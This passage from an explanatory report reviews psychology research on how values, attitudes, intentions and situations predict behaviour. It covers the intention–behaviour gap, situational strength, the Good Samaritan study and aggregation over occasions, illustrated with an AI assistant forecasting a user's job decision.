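| Children's health | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| Driving | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Health in general | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Various | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| All six reviews | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.22 |

Both pooled correlations fall by about half, from 0.30 to 0.14 and from 0.42 to 0.22, once researchers take past behaviour into account. Much of the predictive power of attitudes and intentions therefore comes from their overlap with past behaviour, which is itself a useful predictor. Conner and Norman think the lower figures may be somewhat too low. People usually answer questions about past and later behaviour in the same format, which makes those answers agree more and leaves less for attitudes to explain. The lower figures also come from fewer studies, 239 in each case. Studies of values and behaviour seldom adjust for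 past behaviour, so their results are best compared with the unadjusted correlations of 0.30 and 0.42.

An older meta-analysis, *Attitudes and the prediction of behavior* (Kraus, 1995), pooled 88 studies and found a higher average correlation of 0.38, well over twice Wicker's. Kraus covered a different set of studies, so the more recent figure of 0.30 does not mean that attitudes have lost influence. Kraus also confirmed that correlations were higher when attitude and behaviour were equally specific, when people had direct experience of the thing they were judging, and when they reported their own behaviour.

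As with values, all these figures call for caution, because prediction can look stronger when people report their own behaviour. Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, cite a review in which intention and perceived control over the act together explained 31 per cent of the variance in self-reported behaviour, but 20 per cent in objectively measured behaviour. For physical activity the figures were 26 and 12 per cent.

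Some kinds of attitude predict behaviour better than others. In their 2025 review, Conner and Norman separate experiential attitudes, which concern how pleasant an act would be, from instrumental ones, which concern how beneficial it would be. Experiential attitudes correlated with behaviour at 0.30 and instrumental attitudes at 0.19. A forecaster should therefore give more weight to the user's dread of sixty-hour weeks than to her opinion that the job would be good for her career. An adviser may have reason to do the opposite if the user wants her considered judgement to prevail.

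### The gap between intending and doing

Intentions predict behaviour better than attitudes or values do, but people often fail to carry them out. Prestwich et al. (2015) describe a review by Sheeran of studies on exercise, condom use and cancer screening. In the median study, 47 per cent of people who intended to act failed to do so, while only 7 per cent of those who did not intend to act did so anyway. Psychologists call this mismatch the intention–behaviour gap, and it is due almost entirely to people who intend to act but don't.

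*How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?* (2013), a meta-analysis of ten studies with 3,899 people, gives the full breakdown for exercise at the level health authorities recommend:

| | Exercised enough | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to | 42% | 36% |
| Did not intend to | 2% | 21% |

Of those who intended to exercise, 46 per cent did not follow through. This result is much the same as the pooled correlation of 0.42, although it sounds worse. With intention and exercise as yes-or-no measures, the correlation in the table is 0.38. A forecaster who predicted that everyone would do as they intended would be right about 62 per cent of the time. Without knowing anyone's intentions, the forecaster could still be right about 56 per cent of the time by predicting that nobody would exercise enough.

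The forecaster is wrong much more often about people who intend to act than about people who don't. Only about one in eleven of the people who did not intend to exercise did it anyway, so a stated intention *not* to act is good evidence. If the user says she has no intention of taking the job, the assistant can be fairly confident that she won't. Her saying that she will take it is weaker evidence, though probably better than a resolution to exercise. Intentions generally predict easy acts better than difficult ones, and accepting an offer may take one email, while exercise takes effort every week.

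Intentions also have to last until the person acts. In seven studies of physical activity that Conner and Norman describe in their 2022 paper, intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 among people with stable intentions and at 0.27 among people with unstable ones. A decision the user has held for three weeks is therefore much better evidence of what she will do than one she reached this morning after a row with her manager.

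These correlations leave open whether intentions cause behaviour. Experiments can address this by changing some people's intentions and comparing their behaviour with a control group's. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, pooled 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing intentions. On average, the experiments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by a smaller 0.36. (A standard deviation measures the typical spread among people.) Behaviour also rose less than intentions in 11 experiments on physical activity that Rhodes and Dickau pooled, by 0.15 compared with 0.45.

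Conner and Norman's 2022 paper draws a sharper contrast between the experiments and the correlational studies. Expressed as correlations, the experimental effects range from 0.08 to 0.18, compared with 0.40 to 0.48 in reviews of correlational studies. But the two sets of figures measure different things. Webb and Sheeran's difference of 0.36 standard deviations converts to a correlation of about 0.18 between behaviour and *which group a person was in*, and the treatment had changed intentions by only two-thirds of a standard deviation. If intentions affected behaviour as strongly as the pooled correlation of 0.42 suggests, a change of that size would raise behaviour by about 0.28 standard deviations, slightly less than Webb and Sheeran found.

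Some of that effect probably didn't come from changes in intentions. Webb and Sheeran found 15 experiments that barely changed intentions but still raised behaviour by 0.20 standard deviations, perhaps by making people more confident that they could carry out the behaviour. The experiments are good evidence that intentions matter, but they don't show exactly how much.

### From a value to an act in three steps

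In Fishbein and Ajzen's theory of reasoned action, a favourable attitude towards an act and the sense that other people expect it both lead to an intention, which leads to the act. Values can be added at the start of this chain. In the case of the job offer, the user values benevolence, so she dislikes the idea of a job with very long hours. That dislike leads her to form an intention to decline, and she then acts on it.

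Each link is a correlation well below 1, and the losses multiply. Conner and Norman's pooled figures supply two of the links: 0.51 between attitude and intention, and 0.42 between intention and behaviour. For the link between value and attitude, take 0.30 as an illustration. It is close to the 0.31 that Feldman and colleagues found between self-enhancement values and tolerance of unethical conduct. Now consider someone whose score on the value is one standard deviation above average:

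| Step | Correlation | Expected position above the average |
|---|---|---|
| Value to attitude | 0.30 (illustrative) | Attitude: 0.30 standard deviations |
| Attitude to intention | 0.51 | Intention: 0.15 standard deviations |
| Intention to act | 0.42 | Act: 0.06 standard deviations |

The implied correlation between value and act is 0.30 × 0.51 × 0.42, or about 0.06, so the two would share less than half of one per cent of their variance. None of the three correlations in the chain is unusually weak, and two are among the stronger ones in this field.

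Multiplying the links assumes full mediation: the value affects the act only through the attitude, and the attitude affects it only through the intention. It also assumes that nothing else, such as upbringing, influences more than one of the four. The pooled figures are a reason to doubt these assumptions. If attitudes worked only through intentions, they would correlate with behaviour at 0.51 × 0.42, or 0.21, but the observed correlation is 0.30. Conner and Norman calculate that attitude and behaviour still have a partial correlation of 0.12 when intention is held constant. Using the observed 0.30 in place of the last two links raises the estimated correlation between value and act from 0.06 to 0.09.

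However, the leftover 0.12 need not be a direct effect of attitudes on behaviour. Youjae Yi and colleagues showed in 1989 that the apparent role of intentions depends partly on how reliably researchers measure them. If the measure of intention is noisy, holding it constant removes only part of attitude's influence through the real intention, and the rest looks like a direct effect. Conner and Norman found that the leftover correlation shrank to 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they also controlled for past behaviour.

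Measurement error also lowers the product, because attitude and intention each appear in two links, so the error in each counts twice. If both measures had a reliability of 0.80, correcting for this would raise the product from 0.06 to about 0.10.

Most published correlations between values and value-expressive behaviour are still higher, between 0.2 and 0.5, and the chain alone cannot account for them. The value and the attitude would have to correlate at 0.93 for the chain to produce even the 0.20 that Feldman and colleagues observed between self-enhancement and lying for a bonus. Part of the difference must come from routes that the chain omits. Values may influence which friends people choose, where they work and which habits they form, and these can shape an act long after anyone deliberated about it. Someone who values tradition may go to church every week without forming a new attitude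 or intention each time.

Study design probably accounts for much of the rest, because researchers usually choose acts that fit the value and ask about behaviour over months rather than a single act. Self-report may also inflate the figures. In the Polish study of everyday activities, the acts were not chosen to fit particular values, and the results for single acts look more like the product of the chain.

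### Comparing like with like

Comparing the average correlations for values and attitudes would not show which predicts behaviour better. In the Polish study, values correlated with sets of ten everyday acts at 0.32 on average, slightly above the pooled 0.30 for attitudes. But the 0.32 describes a broad pattern of behaviour that the researchers had selected for its strength, while the 0.30 mostly describes one kind of behaviour at a time.

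Ajzen and Fishbein later stated the other half of their matching principle, which Frymier and Nadler call the principle of aggregation. A general attitude predicts a domain of related behaviour, even though it cannot predict which acts a person will perform. Somebody who cares about the environment might recycle, take the train, eat less meat or insulate the loft. Her general attitude predicts how much she does for the environment overall better than it predicts whether she recycles. Values are broader still, so the same reasoning applies to them.

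An invented example shows how an attitude can predict a single act better than a value does, while the value better predicts the total across many acts. Suppose there are twenty environmental acts, and each correlates at 0.10 with every other act and with a value. An attitude towards recycling correlates at 0.40 with recycling and at 0.04 with each of the other nineteen acts, because people who recycle do slightly more of those too.

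| Predictor | Correlation with recycling | Correlation with the total of all twenty acts |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Attitude towards recycling | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The attitude predicts recycling four times as well as the value does, but the value is clearly better at predicting the total across all twenty acts. The value has a small influence on every act, and these influences add up, while the attitude has a large influence on recycling and very little on the rest.

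To predict whether the user will take this job, an assistant should therefore ask what she thinks of it and whether she intends to take it. Her values are better suited to predicting how she will divide her time between work and family over the next several years, although that prediction will still be rough.

A practical drawback of specific questions is that every choice needs new ones. A value profile can be ready before the job offer arrives, but the user can't have an attitude towards the job until she has heard of it. An intention forms later still, and by the time it is firm she may no longer want advice. The best predictor is therefore often missing while she is still making up her mind, which is when an adviser would be most useful.

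Asking people a question can also change how well their intentions predict their behaviour. Conner and Norman describe studies in which researchers asked people how much they would regret not using a sports centre or not attending cervical screening. People's intentions then better predicted whether they went, but only when the regret question came before the question about intention. This is probably because people took the regret into account while they were deciding. If the assistant wants the user to reach a decision she will keep to, it should ask how she would feel about missing evenings with her father before it asks whether she plans to accept.

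## When does the situation outweigh a person's values?

Situations outweigh values most clearly when they leave people little choice or make one course of action obviously right. Nearly everyone then does the same thing, so a forecaster can predict their behaviour without knowing their values. Psychologists often claim that such situations also weaken the link between what people are like and what they do. Studies of jobs and of social pressure support this claim, but the evidence is less consistent than many people assume.

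### Mischel and the idea of situational strength

In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel argued in *Personality and Assessment* that people behave too inconsistently for broad personality traits to describe them well. Critics pointed out that correlations between personality and behaviour seldom exceeded 0.30, or at most 0.40. Some concluded that situations matter more than personality, a view called situationism. The dispute lasted more than two decades, according to *The Person-Situation Debate*, a chapter of a W. W. Norton personality textbook. It was about traits, but most correlations between values and behaviour are no higher than those for traits.

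Mischel later asked the more useful question of when individual differences matter. His answer became known as situational strength, meaning how clearly and forcefully a situation signals what to do. *Dissecting Situational Strength* (Dalal, Meyer and colleagues, 2012) illustrates it with traffic lights. At a red light almost everyone stops, whatever their temperament, but at a yellow light daring drivers speed up and cautious ones brake.

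Researchers later measured situational strength in so many ways that their results were hard to compare. *A Review and synthesis of situational strength in the organizational sciences* (Meyer, Dalal and Hermida, 2010) sorted these measures into four facets. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Facet | Meaning | A stronger situation | A weaker situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | How easily people can tell what they should do | A notice about hand-washing hangs on the door of a hospital ward | A wedding guest abroad doesn't know whether to bring money or a gift |
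| Consistency | Whether the signals agree | Both parents want a teenager home by ten | One parent says ten and the other says midnight |
| Constraints | How far outside forces limit the choice | A party guest has to catch the last train at eleven | The guest lives next door |
| Consequences | How much depends on the choice | A parent straps a baby into a car seat | A couple picks a film for the evening |

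The same job offer can be a strong situation for one person and a weak one for another. If the user's rent has gone up, her partner is out of work and nobody else is hiring, constraints and consequences would push almost anyone in her position to accept. If she has savings and a job she likes, her decision can depend much more on her own priorities. A situation can also be strong on one facet and weak on another. For example, a great deal may depend on her choice, but the signals conflict because her partner urges her to accept and her father begs her not to.

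To forecast her decision, an assistant should therefore find out about her finances before it consults her value profile. To advise her, it needs the profile whatever her finances are, because someone who has no real choice about taking the job may still care a great deal about which evenings she can keep free.

### Behaving alike and being hard to predict

The idea of situational strength contains two hypotheses. The restricted variance hypothesis is that people behave more alike in strong situations. The other, which may be called the weakened-link hypothesis, is that dispositions such as values and traits correlate less with behaviour in strong situations. The first can be true without the second, because a correlation depends on what share of the differences in people's behaviour is associated with their dispositions, and that share can stay the same when all the differences shrink.

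At an invented firm, employees work different amounts of overtime, partly because some value achievement more than others do and partly for unrelated reasons. The table shows how much spread in weekly hours (standard deviation) comes from each source, first with no rule on overtime and then under three possible rules.

| Overtime rule | Spread due to achievement values | Spread due to everything else | Total spread | Correlation between value and overtime |
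|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 hours | 4.5 hours | 4.7 hours | 0.32 |
| Shrinks all differences equally | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.32 |
| Mostly shrinks differences due to values | 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.10 |
| Mostly shrinks unrelated differences | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.55 |

Every rule makes the employees more alike, but the correlation can stay the same, fall or rise. It might rise if the firm allowed overtime only on projects that employees volunteer for. Managers could then no longer impose extra hours on people who didn't want them, so the remaining overtime would be a better sign of who wanted to get ahead.

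When nearly everyone makes the same yes-or-no choice, the correlation between values and that choice cannot be very high. Suppose that 95 per cent of people accept an offer, and that everyone who refuses is in the half of the population that scores higher on benevolence. The correlation between being in that half and refusing would be only 0.23, even though nobody in the other half refuses. A forecaster who ignored values and predicted that everyone would accept would be right 95 per cent of the time. *Proposal of a Nonlinear Interaction of Person and Situation (NIPS) model* compares situations in which nearly everyone acts the same way to very easy or very difficult test questions, which do little to tell people apart.

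### What the tests found

For decades, researchers largely took for granted that strong situations weaken the effect of personality on behaviour. Cooper and Withey (2009), in *The Strong Situation Hypothesis*, traced this claim to its origins, examined the evidence for it, and found that the evidence fell short of the claim.

The claim that behaviour varies less in strong situations now has much better support. *Revisiting situational strength* (Li, Balliet and colleagues, 2024) pooled 301 samples with 25,670 people in social dilemmas, experiments in which each participant gains by acting selfishly but everyone does worse if all of them do so. The researchers classified situations as strong or weak on theoretical grounds and checked the classification against people's ratings. Cooperation varied less in the strong situations. In an analysis of 138 experimental conditions, it also varied less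 where raters perceived the situation as stronger.

This result leaves the weakened-link hypothesis open, because a narrower spread of cooperation is compatible with any of the three outcomes in the invented firm. The lead researcher's doctoral thesis, which includes the meta-analysis, treats whether strong situations can neutralize dispositions as a question still to be examined. In *Unlocking Personality* (2025), Li also found an exception to restricted variance. In experiments that paid people for dishonesty, strong situations could increase the differences between people if they also gave them a good opportunity to express their dispositions. A large reward for a lie nobody can detect might do this, because it tempts some people but not others.

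Higher stakes don't always make people behave more alike either. *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026) reports an online experiment in which 1,195 people each divided either real or imaginary money with someone who had no say. Choices about imaginary money clustered more closely around an equal split, although the researchers had expected real money to narrow the range. A replication with 308 people and £5 instead of £1 gave the same pattern. Even £5 is a small sum, so the results don't show how people choose when something like rent is at stake. They do suggest that people agree more easily on what is fair when they don't have to give up real money.

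The best evidence that situations can weaken the link between values and behaviour comes from research on personality traits and job performance. Judge and Zapata (2015), in *The Person–Situation Debate Revisited*, collected studies that each correlated these traits with performance in a single occupation. They then used a database of occupations to measure how much freedom each job allowed and how serious its outcomes were. All five broad traits predicted performance better in jobs with less structure, more discretion and more variety. Chief executives and hairdressers, for example, have more of this freedom than ticket agents.

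The seriousness of the outcomes made less difference. Judge and Zapata had expected traits to predict performance less well where mistakes have serious consequences or other people's safety is at stake, but they found this only for agreeableness and openness to experience. Constraints and unclear expectations therefore seem to matter more consistently than consequences, at least across occupations. An occupation is a coarse measure of a situation, though, because one ticket agent may have a stricter manager than another.

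Judge and Zapata also compared the effects of a job's general strength with those of its demands for particular traits. Extraversion, for example, predicted performance better in jobs that require social skills, while agreeableness was less of an advantage in competitive ones. For four of the five traits, these demands explained more of the differences between studies than strength did. If values work in the same way, a forecaster should ask whether a value is relevant to the choice, as well as how much freedom the person has. A high benevolence score is little help in predicting whether someone will accept a job that leaves her family life unchanged, even if she is entirely free to refuse it.

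Other findings on whether the situation changes the effect of personality are mixed. *Situational Strength Cues from Social Sources at Work* describes an earlier meta-analysis in which conscientiousness predicted performance less well in tightly controlled jobs, such as operating nuclear equipment, than in loosely structured ones, such as writing poetry. Dalal and colleagues measured situational strength by asking workers about their own jobs, and found that it changed how conscientiousness and agreeableness related to helpful and harmful conduct at work. But *Behavioral Consistency within the Prisoner’s Dilemma Game*, which used versions of a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate, found that personality and the features of the game had about equally large effects on cooperation, and that neither altered the effect of the other.

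### Social pressure and norms

*Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (Wallace, Paulson and colleagues, 2005) tested whether social pressure, of the kind LaPiere's hotel staff may have felt, generally weakens the link between attitudes and behaviour. It pooled 1,001 results from 797 studies and accounted for how much social pressure people felt to perform each behaviour and how difficult they found it.

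At average levels of pressure and difficulty, attitudes correlated with behaviour at 0.41. When both were one standard deviation above average, the correlation was 0.30. For a choice that splits people evenly, this is roughly the difference between 70 and 65 correct forecasts in a hundred. Attitudes predicted behaviour less well when pressure and difficulty were high, but they were still far from useless. The studies compared covered different behaviours, so other differences between those behaviours may explain some of the drop.

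A 2017 study of four countries by Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues did not support the normative-pressure hypothesis, which predicts that the values under the most social pressure generally have the weakest links to behaviour. Bardi and Schwartz had suspected in 2003 that norms hide the influence of values such as benevolence, which would produce this pattern.

The hypothesis may have failed because pressure depends more on the occasion than on the value. Someone may feel obliged to help when a colleague asks in front of the whole office, but not when she notices the same colleague struggling alone. A question about how often she has helped people combines the two occasions. Wallace and colleagues' result can therefore hold for particular behaviours even though norms don't explain why some values predict behaviour better than others.

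The weak results for benevolence need another explanation, which may be that most people rate it highly and their scores differ too little to predict much. The failed test also casts some doubt on the idea that requiring all children to be kind at school hides differences in their concern for others, although the four-country study did not include classroom observations.

### The Good Samaritan experiment

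*From Jerusalem to Jericho* (Darley and Batson, 1973) is the best-known demonstration that a small change in circumstances can affect a moral act. Darley and Batson measured different ways of being religious among students at Princeton Theological Seminary, including religion as a means to other ends, as an end in itself, and as a search for meaning. At a later session, each student had to walk to the next building to record a short talk. Some were to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help a robbery victim whom a priest has passed by, and the others on jobs for seminary graduates.

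Before each student left, an assistant told him that he was late, that the other building was ready for him, or that he had a few minutes to spare. On the way, the student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned. The man worked for the researchers and recorded what the student did.

| What the assistant said | Students | Offered help | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few minutes to spare | 8 | 5 | 63% |
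| Ready for you now | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| You're late | 10 | 1 | 10% |

The topic of the talk made less difference. Of the students about to discuss the parable of the Good Samaritan, 53 per cent helped, compared with 29 per cent of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Several students on their way to talk about the parable stepped over the man in the doorway. None of the measures of religiosity predicted who would help; their correlations with helping were between −0.03 and 0.06.

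The study included only 40 students, too few to show that character hardly matters, though people often cite it as proof of this. The 63 per cent rate comes from eight people and has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 24 to 91 per cent. The 10 per cent rate comes from ten people, and its interval runs from near zero to 45 per cent. Hurry probably reduced helping, but these intervals are too wide to tell by how much.

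The small sample is an even greater problem for the results that were not significant. The topic of the talk correlated with helping at 0.25, and a study of this size would fail to detect a true correlation that large about two times in three. It would fail to detect a correlation of 0.20, which is fairly large for a value and a single act, more than three times in four. So the parable may have reminded students of a value and made them more likely to act on it, as the environmental reminder did in Verplanken and Holland's television experiment.

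Darley and Batson also measured religiosity rather than values. All the participants had chosen to train at a seminary, so they probably varied less in their concern for others than the general public does. Only one of the ten hurried students helped, so no measure of character could have predicted much about that group.

The hurried students' values may have favoured both stopping and hurrying on. Each was hurrying because the experimenter was relying on him to arrive, so stopping to help the man meant letting the experimenter down. Darley and Batson thought this conflict explained why some students didn't stop better than callousness did. Those students seemed anxious when they arrived. Others had noticed the man but, under time pressure, didn't realize he might need help until an interviewer asked about him later.

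An adviser can help prevent that kind of oversight. For example, if an employer wants an answer by tomorrow, an AI assistant could suggest that the user ask for another week.

Character did seem to affect *how* the students helped. Among the 16 who offered help, those who saw religion as a search for meaning gave more tentative help, while those with orthodox beliefs were more likely to insist on staying with the man after he had said he was all right. Darley and Batson suggested that the situation controls people's instant decision about whether to stop, but that people then have time to express their personalities in what they do next. This idea fits the theory of situational strength, but it is based on a correlation of −0.53 among 16 students, with a confidence interval from about −0.81 to −0.05, which the researchers found only after their main predictions about religiosity had failed.

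### Comparing the size of the effects

A fall from 63 to 10 per cent sounds much more impressive than a correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 between a value and an act. In 1983 the psychologists David Funder and Daniel Ozer made the two comparable by converting classic situational effects into correlations. The table gives their figures, as W. W. Norton reproduces them, alongside some of the correlations for values from earlier sections. It omits minus signs because only the size matters here.

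| Influence | Behaviour | Correlation | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation of the victim | Obeying orders to hurt someone | 0.42 | 18% |
| Hurry | Helping a stranger | 0.39 | 15% |
| Number of bystanders | Helping in an emergency | 0.38 | 14% |
| Closeness of the authority figure | Obeying orders to hurt someone | 0.36 | 13% |
| Size of a payment | Changing one's attitude | 0.36 | 13% |
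| Stimulation values | Acts chosen to express them | 0.47 | 22% |
| Personal values | Cultural position of the party voted for | 0.28 | 8% |
| Self-enhancement values | Lying for a bonus | 0.20 | 4% |

Situationists had dismissed personality as a weak predictor of behaviour because its correlations reached only about 0.40. Most of the classic situational effects are slightly smaller than that, and none is much larger. These effects are also unusually large for social psychology. A review of the field that W. W. Norton cites put the typical situational effect at 0.21, almost the same as the correlation between self-enhancement values and lying.

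The comparison is evidence against the claim that situations matter and dispositions don't, but it can't show which matters more in daily life. The size of a situation's effect depends on how different the experimenters make their conditions. If Darley and Batson had told one group that they were ten seconds late and another that they were on time, the effect of hurry would presumably have been smaller. Values vary only as much as they happen to among the participants. The value correlations for stimulation and voting also rest on reports of behaviour, while the experimenters observed helping and obedience directly.

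Situations can strongly affect behaviour without making dispositions matter less, because a situation can change how everyone behaves while leaving the differences between people intact. Almost everybody talks more at a party than in a queue at a government office, but W. W. Norton points out that the most talkative guest will probably also be the most talkative person in the queue.

### People choose and interpret their situations

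Experimenters assign people to situations at random, but outside the laboratory people partly choose their own. Kesberg and Keller (2018), in *The Relation Between Human Values and Perceived Situation Characteristics in Everyday Life*, cite research in which people with conservation values pursued conventional careers, while those who valued openness to change went into artistic and investigative professions. A nurse may look after patients because her job requires it, as her colleagues will whatever their values, but her values may have led her to become a nurse. A study that compared only nurses on the same ward would miss this influence.

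Values may also affect how people interpret situations. Kesberg and Keller asked 238 people in the United States and Germany to reconstruct a day and describe how they experienced its events. People who valued power reported more situations involving deception, and those who valued benevolence or universalism reported fewer. People who valued tradition reported more conflict and threat, while those who valued self-direction reported less. Many of the other predicted links did not appear, and the researchers concluded that there was no clear overall pattern.

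The study could not show whether people who value power enter more competitive settings, where they really are deceived more often, or see deception where other people would not. Kesberg and Keller cite earlier research in which situations themselves accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in how people experience them, and differences between people accounted for the other 30 per cent. Values can explain only part of that 30 per cent, since personality and mood also contribute.

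An assistant forecasting the user's decision should therefore ask how the job offer came about. If a recruiter approached her unprompted, the offer is weak evidence of her priorities. But if she spent three months applying for posts with sixty-hour weeks, those applications may be better evidence of what she will decide than her benevolence score.

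## How much does one person's behaviour vary from one occasion to the next?

One person's behaviour varies a great deal from hour to hour, often more than average behaviour differs between people. A person's average over many occasions is much steadier, which is one reason values predict patterns of behaviour better than single acts.

### The honesty tests

The classic evidence of inconsistency comes from Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May, who gave about 11,000 American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when the children thought nobody could find out. A child might mark her own test with the answer key in front of her, or report her own score in an athletic contest. In *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hartshorne and May reported that honesty on one kind of test correlated with honesty on another at only about 0.2. They concluded that children's honesty was a set of habits tied to particular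 situations rather than a general trait.

Mischel drew on these results in his 1968 critique of personality traits, but the same data also contain evidence of consistency. Children who copied from an answer key usually did so again on a similar test several months later, with a correlation of nearly 0.8. When Hartshorne and May combined several cheating tests into a battery, scores on one battery correlated with scores on another at about 0.5. The low figure of 0.2 comes from comparing a single act with another single act in a different situation.

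### Single moments and averages

William Fleeson proposed in 2001 that both sides of the dispute over traits were right, because they were describing different things. In three studies lasting two to three weeks, participants reported several times a day how they had just been behaving. They might rate how talkative or hard-working they had been. Fleeson called behaviour at one moment a personality state, and described a trait as the distribution of a person's states, with its own average and spread.

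*Personality traits and value preferences at different levels of their hierarchical structure* (Skimina, 2020) sums up the main result, which is that states varied more between moments in the same person's life than between people. Quiet people regularly acted outgoing, and outgoing people were often quiet. Yet each person's average hardly changed from one part of the study to another, so people who were more talkative than others one week were also more talkative the next.

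Some of the variation within people is measurement error. If someone taps the wrong number on her phone, this looks like a change in her behaviour. *What Predicts Within-Variance After Correcting for Measurement Error?* re-analysed studies in applied psychology that had measured the same people repeatedly. On average, 52 per cent of the variation was within people, but this fell to 41 per cent after a correction for unreliable measures. Uncorrected figures therefore overstate how much people change from one occasion to the next, though the real change is still large.

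*Assessing Validity and Bias of Within-Person Variability in Affect and Personality* followed 399 people for a week, with up to five reports a day. People's own judgements of how variable they were agreed only weakly with how much their reports varied, so an assistant can't find out how variable a user is simply by asking her.

### Value states

Values can also vary from moment to moment. Skimina and colleagues distinguish a value trait, which is how important a value is to someone in general, from a value state, which is how important it is to them during a particular activity. The questionnaires described so far measure value traits. To measure value states, the researchers recruited 374 people in Poland, mostly women, with an average age of 24, and sent prompts to their phones seven times a day for seven days.

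At each prompt, the participant reported what she had been doing for the past 15 minutes and whether she had chosen the activity or had it imposed on her. She then rated how important each of nine goals had been to her during the activity, from 1 (not important at all) to 4 (very important). The goals included avoiding danger, enjoying herself, being better at something than others, and helping people she cared about. The researchers left out tradition because they assumed that people seldom pursue it in everyday activities.

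Participants described 13,873 activities and said that 31 per cent of them were imposed. Skimina and colleagues used only the voluntary ones to test which activities were associated with which values, because they assumed that imposed acts don't reflect what a person values. After they removed unusable answers, 9,416 acts by 369 people remained, about 26 per person.

Skimina reported that value states, like Fleeson's personality states, varied more within people than between them. Less than half of the variation therefore reflected lasting differences between people, so the correlation between a person's ratings of the same goal at two random moments would be below 0.5. In *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2018) also found that the order of importance differed substantially between value states and value traits. They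 inferred that a value's importance at a given moment depends more on the situation than on the person's general priorities.

People rated avoiding danger as most important when they were travelling in a vehicle, and doing better than others as most important when they were studying. Almost everyone in a car wants to avoid a crash, so a high rating for safety on the motorway is weak evidence of how much a driver values security compared with other drivers.

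Activities can also bring values to mind. People who generally valued caring more did not take part in religious practices more often, but people tended to value caring more while they were taking part. Skimina suggests that someone may go to church because of tradition and, once there, pray for her family. An assistant that inferred from her prayer that she was unusually concerned for her family would be mistaking an effect of going to church for its cause.

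Participants described each activity before they rated the goals, so they may have inferred some ratings from what they had just written. However, the circular pattern of compatible and conflicting values appeared in activities that people had chosen but not in those imposed on them, which suggests that the ratings reflect more than such inference. If participants had only worked out which values fit each activity, the pattern should have appeared in both. A follow-up, *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states* (2021), sampled value states in three separate weeks and found that their structure was stable over time.

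### Why averages are steadier than single acts

In a study published in 1979, the psychologist Seymour Epstein had students record their feelings and behaviour every day for several weeks. One day's record usually correlated only weakly with another's, but averages over about two weeks often correlated at 0.8 or higher. The correlations were higher because averaging removed much of what was peculiar to each day, not because the students had become more consistent.

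A formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910 gives the size of this effect. Suppose a researcher observes many people performing several acts of the same kind, such as helping, and any two of the acts correlate at *r*. If each act has a variance of 1, the person's general tendency accounts for *r* of it, because the acts have nothing else in common. The other 1 − *r* is specific to the occasion.

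Now average *k* acts for each person. The tendency is the same in every act, so averaging leaves its variance at *r*. The occasion-specific parts are unrelated to one another and partly cancel, which reduces their variance to (1 − *r*)/*k*. The reliability of the average is the tendency's share of the total:

reliability = *r* / [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*] = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

If we average ten acts that correlate at 0.20 with one another, the person's tendency contributes 0.20 to the variance of the average and the occasions contribute 0.80/10, or 0.08. The reliability of the average is 0.20/0.28, or about 0.71. We would expect the same correlation between this average and the average of ten other such acts. For four tests the formula gives 0.50, close to what Hartshorne and May found for their batteries.

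The table adds how well the average would predict one further act by the same person.

| Acts observed | Reliability of their average | Correlation of the average with the next single act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.45 |

The two columns diverge because averaging cancels out the peculiarities of past occasions but not those of the next one. After fifty observations, a forecaster knows almost exactly how helpful someone generally is, but that person's helpfulness on the fifty-first occasion still depends mostly on other things, such as whether they are late or like the person asking.

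The formula also explains how Fleeson's two results can both be true. If reports from two random moments correlate at 0.30, 70 per cent of the variation is within people, but the average of 25 such reports still has a reliability of 0.91. A week of phone prompts can therefore give a good picture of a person's typical week even if no single report does.

This calculation assumes that the occasions are independent, which is only roughly true. Someone's reports from one fortnight all come from a time when she has the same job, the same household and perhaps the same illness. Her average may look very stable from week to week because her circumstances have not changed, and it may shift when they do.

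The link between values and behaviour also seems stronger when behaviour is aggregated over a longer period. Skimina found weaker links in the week of phone reports than in the Polish study of 209 everyday acts, in which people recalled a whole year. Skimina attributes the difference to the shorter period, though biased memories of the year may account for some of it. In the year-long data, broad groups of values, such as conservation, predicted broad categories of activity better than narrow values did. For narrow categories, the two did about equally well.

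### If–then patterns

Averaging treats everything specific to an occasion as noise, but some of it is a regular response to a particular kind of situation. Mischel and Yuichi Shoda made this argument in the 1990s. Over six weeks at a summer camp, they and their colleagues had recorded how each child behaved in several recurring situations, such as being teased by another child or warned by an adult. Children who were about equally aggressive overall could differ in when they were aggressive. One boy might lash out when adults warned him but not when other children approached him, while another did the reverse. These patterns tended to recur over the summer.

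Mischel and Shoda called a person's stable responses to particular situations if–then patterns. For example, *if* an adult warns a certain boy, *then* he lashes out. These patterns help explain why children in Hartshorne and May's tests were so consistent over several months in whether they copied from an answer key, although their honesty in general was not consistent. Each child met the same temptation again and responded in the same way.

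An invented example shows how much a forecaster can gain from such patterns. Each of two employees helps on half of all occasions, and the two kinds of request in the table are equally common.

| | Helps when a colleague asks in private | Helps when a manager asks in front of the team | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First employee | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Second employee | 20% | 80% | 50% |

A forecaster who knew only the overall rates would be right half the time, while one who knew the patterns would be right 80 per cent of the time. The employees' value profiles might not help, because both employees could honestly give benevolence the same rating.

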